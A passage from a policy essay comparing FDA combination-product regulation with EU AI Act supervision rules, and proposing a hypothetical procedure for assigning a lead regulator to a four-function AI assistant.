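AI Now's distinction still works well for hiring, where a tester knows what the tool is supposed to do. It now seems too pessimistic about testing frontier models. Nobody can list every harm a model might cause, but developers do test models against capability thresholds for a few named dangers, such as biological weapons. A regulator could require those tests without claiming that they cover every harm.

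Later work has considered risks that arise before a model is sold. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that an approval scheme would be legally sound in the United States but would need to be more flexible than earlier schemes. It also warns that research can be dangerous, as well as development. The July attack supports this warning because it involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

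*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes rigorous outside audits of the leading AI companies' safety and security practices. It notes that the United States began requiring approval of drugs before sale only after a medicine, sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people in 1937, and expresses hope that AI auditing can improve without a similar disaster. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes that regulators observe systems while they operate, with clear routes for raising problems and possibly the power to suspend a system. Oversight today, it says, relies mainly on what companies report afterwards.

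### Where the comparison breaks

A laboratory can test a stent without its drug coating, but nobody can reliably remove a model's hiring ability and test what is left. A developer can train the model to refuse hiring tasks, but the ability may still be there. Duties for each part of a combination product can therefore carry over to AI as duties to test and restrict each function. The FDA's rules on how to manufacture each part have no real equivalent, because one training process produces all the functions.

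Classification is also harder under the AI Act because it lists high-risk uses but doesn't define a function. A provider could describe applicant ranking as a separate function, or as part of a broader one called "summarising documents". The Prevor and Genus cases took a long time even though US law defines "drug" and "device".

A frontier model's uses are also less fixed than a drug's. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a purpose the FDA never reviewed, but they are trained to make that decision, and the drug's maker has limited freedom to promote the unapproved purpose. Anyone can try a new use for a chatbot without a prescription or the provider's knowledge.

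Frequent updates are easier to handle because the FDA already has a method for them. Under a predetermined change control plan, the maker of an AI device agrees in advance which changes are acceptable and which would trigger a new review. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls this the standout innovation in the FDA's approach to AI, but warns that the agency is worse at monitoring products after sale than at reviewing them beforehand. That weakness matters more for an assistant that changes every few weeks. A plan can cover small changes to a model, but replacing it with a new model that has new abilities would usually fall outside the plan.

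The most damaging difference is that frontier models don't need approval before sale. The AI Now Institute explains that premarket review makes the manufacturer prove its case, while enforcement after the fact leaves the hardest work to under-resourced bodies and often comes too late. A company that needs FDA approval also has a strong reason to ask which centre should receive its application, whereas an AI provider that doesn't need approval might prefer not to ask.

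The EU has some review before sale. Stan reports that the Commission can now evaluate models before release, but developers don't need its permission to launch. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment, which providers carry out themselves for most listed uses. When a system under the AI Office's supervision needs an outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for it but must delegate the work to independent assessment bodies, and the provider pays.

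Providers would therefore need a separate incentive to seek an early ruling. Lawmakers could require the largest providers to seek one, or promise that a provider that describes its product honestly won't face a fine for reporting to the wrong authority.

### Who supervises what in the EU

The EU assigns most AI systems to a supervisor based on who built them and what product they belong to. The table combines the rules in the European Commission's *Article 74* and *Article 75*, which are official copies of the amended text. A market surveillance authority is a national body that checks products already on sale.

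| What the provider offers | Who supervises the provider |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A system built on the provider's own model, or on one from the same corporate group | AI Office, unless an exception applies |
| A system that is, or is part of, a designated very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| A system built on another company's model | Usually a national market surveillance authority |
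| A high-risk system related to a regulated product, such as a medical device | Usually the national authority for that product |
| A high-risk system that a bank provides as part of its financial services | Usually the national financial supervisor |
| A high-risk system for the administration of justice | A data protection authority or a similarly independent body |

The recitals to the 2026 amendment give coherence as the reason for the AI Office's share of supervision, since the Commission already has exclusive charge of models. Most exceptions are for areas that already have a specialist regulator. The amendment also extended the AI Office's role to cases where one company in a group develops the model and another develops the system, so a developer can't change its supervisor just by moving an assistant into a subsidiary.

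An ownership test is much easier to apply than primary mode of action, because an inspector can establish who owns a company from its records, without laboratory experiments. But ownership doesn't indicate how dangerous a system is, and the test may assign an assistant built on a licensed model to an authority that knows less about models.

The rules can also assign one system to two authorities. The exception for regulated products applies to systems that the AI Office supervises because one company built both the model and the system. The provision on very large platforms and search engines has no such exception. Suppose a dose function made an assistant a medical device, and the assistant was also part of a designated search engine. Under Article 74, the medical device authority would supervise it, but Article 75 gives the AI Office exclusive charge. The word "exclusively" favours the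 AI Office, but an office that issued early rulings could settle the question before a dispute arose.

### How the EU's authorities have to cooperate

Several provisions resemble the FDA's consultations between centres, with deadlines in some cases.

- If a national authority suspects a provider that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the office to look into the matter. The office has four months to say whether it will act.
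- If a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.
- Before the AI Office restricts or withdraws a system in a country, it must notify that country's authority.
- Providers under the AI Office send it their reports of serious incidents, and it passes the relevant information to the national authority.

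These provisions mainly help authorities deal with problems after a system is on sale. The four-month deadline is for deciding whether to investigate, and Article 75 sets no consequence for missing it. The AI Office must also consult other authorities on applying the Act, but only "where appropriate". A medical regulator is therefore not guaranteed a chance to comment on a general-purpose assistant before patients use it.

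The Commission also enforces the Digital Services Act against very large platforms. According to a recital in the amendment, it can use information gathered under one of these laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. FDA reviewers struggled to get into each other's databases for technical reasons, whereas here a company could keep evidence out of a second investigation by refusing consent.

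National supervision is also split among many authorities and not yet fully set up. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, attributes that number to existing regulators of products and services taking on AI within their own fields. It argues that AI is too closely tied to these products for one authority to supervise every case. Each country with several authorities must name one as a single point of contact. In spring 2026, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed contact points for only eight of the 27 countries, three of them provisional, although the deadline had passed the previous August.

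The AI Office's own procedures for AI systems were still in draft in November 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* asked for better protection for outsiders who give the Commission information. Their information matters because the authorities can't count on the company to report a problem. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

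### No lead in the United States

No US body assigns a lead authority for an AI system. If an American company sold the four-function assistant, the FDA would decide whether the dose function was a medical device. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, could investigate how employers used the ranking function. State officials would enforce their own laws on chatbots and frontier developers. Nobody could order all of them to share a file or tell the company which one to approach first.

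Regulators' claims to authority can overlap when AI prescribes drugs. States generally decide who may practise medicine, while the FDA regulates medical devices, and software that prescribes drugs looks like both a practitioner and a product. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) describes a Utah pilot that allows AI to prescribe without a clinician's oversight. When the paper appeared in June, the FDA had not cleared any autonomous prescribing service, and its January guidance placed autonomous software agents under FDA regulation.

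Coglianese and Crum don't think a single law or lawmaker could govern AI with so many functions. They compare it to knives, which fall under airport security rules, weapons laws and hospital procedures for counting surgical tools. The comparison is persuasive where each rule-maker controls a place or an activity, as an employment regulator does with hiring, but less persuasive for the biology function, because someone planning a weapon won't pass through anything like an airport checkpoint. A country can therefore leave hiring to its employment regulator and still need one authority responsible for the model.

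### What a central office could settle

The FDA's Office of Combination Products has a fairly modest job. The Federal Register lists its purposes as prompt assignment of products, timely and effective review before sale, and consistent regulation afterwards. The office can enforce its assignments because it is part of the FDA commissioner's office, and the three centres report to the commissioner.

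An AI version could name the lead, treat similar products alike, require consultation, set deadlines for advice and step in when advice is late. If it also published short reasons for its decisions, with trade secrets removed, providers could follow its precedents, whereas the FDA's are often confidential.

The office's reach would depend on who created it. The European Commission could settle differences between its own departments, but national authorities don't answer to it as FDA centres answer to the commissioner, so EU lawmakers would have to give the office power over those authorities. In the United States, Congress would have to give it power over federal agencies. Assigning a lead federal agency would still leave state laws in force unless Congress overrode them.

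Such an office could not establish that a model was safe, and naming a lead regulator would not give a consulted regulator more staff. Courts could also overrule the office on what a legal category means, as they overruled the FDA. The office could do little about a use that nobody had declared or reported.

### The assistant under a composite procedure

The procedure below illustrates how the useful features could apply to the four-function assistant. No government uses this procedure, which covers the case where one company developed both the model and the assistant.

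1. Before launch, the developer sends a central office a short description of the four functions, the tools the assistant can use and the functions it excludes. It also recommends a lead authority.
2. The office has 60 days to name the lead, after which the developer's recommendation stands. The ruling binds the authorities but doesn't reduce any duties.
3. The lead consults the medical and employment regulators, which get access to the file and money for the time they spend on it.
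4. The developer carries out the duties on the whole model and on each function, and agrees in advance which changes will trigger new tests or a new lead.

The office can't identify a dominant function at step 2, and it has no precedent for the first such assistant, so it looks for the most significant safety question. That is probably whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, since the harm could be enormous and experts understand this risk less well than the risk of biased hiring. The authority that evaluates models therefore takes the lead, which in the EU is the AI Office.

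The duties on the whole model start before release. The developer tests for dangerous capabilities, protects the weights, monitors tasks from start to finish and reports serious incidents, including those in internal testing. The developer then takes on further duties for each function.

| Function | Additional duties | Authority consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Almost none, beyond telling people when they are dealing with AI | None |
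| Ranking applicants | Data checks, bias tests, human oversight and records | Employment regulator |
| Drug doses | Medical device rules if it is a device, with a fixed version of the model | Medical device regulator |
| Laboratory biology | Filters for weapons requests, and fuller access only for vetted researchers | Biosecurity specialists |

Most updates should trigger new tests and leave the lead alone. Suppose the developer agrees to try each update on 4,000 fresh applications, half from men and half from women with equivalent qualifications. If the shares shortlisted differ by three percentage points or more, the employment regulator reviews the update before release. An unbiased model that shortlists 17.5% of each group would fail by chance about once in 80 updates. A model that would shortlist 20% of men and 15% of women in the long run would fail about 95% of the time. (The three-point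 limit is invented, and a regulator that wanted to catch smaller differences would need more applications.)

Other triggers would include a new function, a new tool, a serious incident, or signs that customers regularly use a function the developer has excluded. The office would reconsider which regulator leads only if the most significant safety question might have changed. For example, the medical regulator might have the better claim to lead if the developer connected the assistant to insulin pumps and let it adjust doses without approval. The duties that apply to the model would stay the same even if the lead changed.

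The weakest step is attaching duties to each function, because it assumes that the assistant classifies each request correctly. If it misclassifies a ranking or dose request as email, the extra safeguards are not applied. The trigger for unexpected use also fails, because the records show only email. Limits on accounts and connected tools would catch some of these cases, and the duties on the whole model would still apply. But a person given an unfair ranking or a wrong dose would not have had the protection designed for that function.
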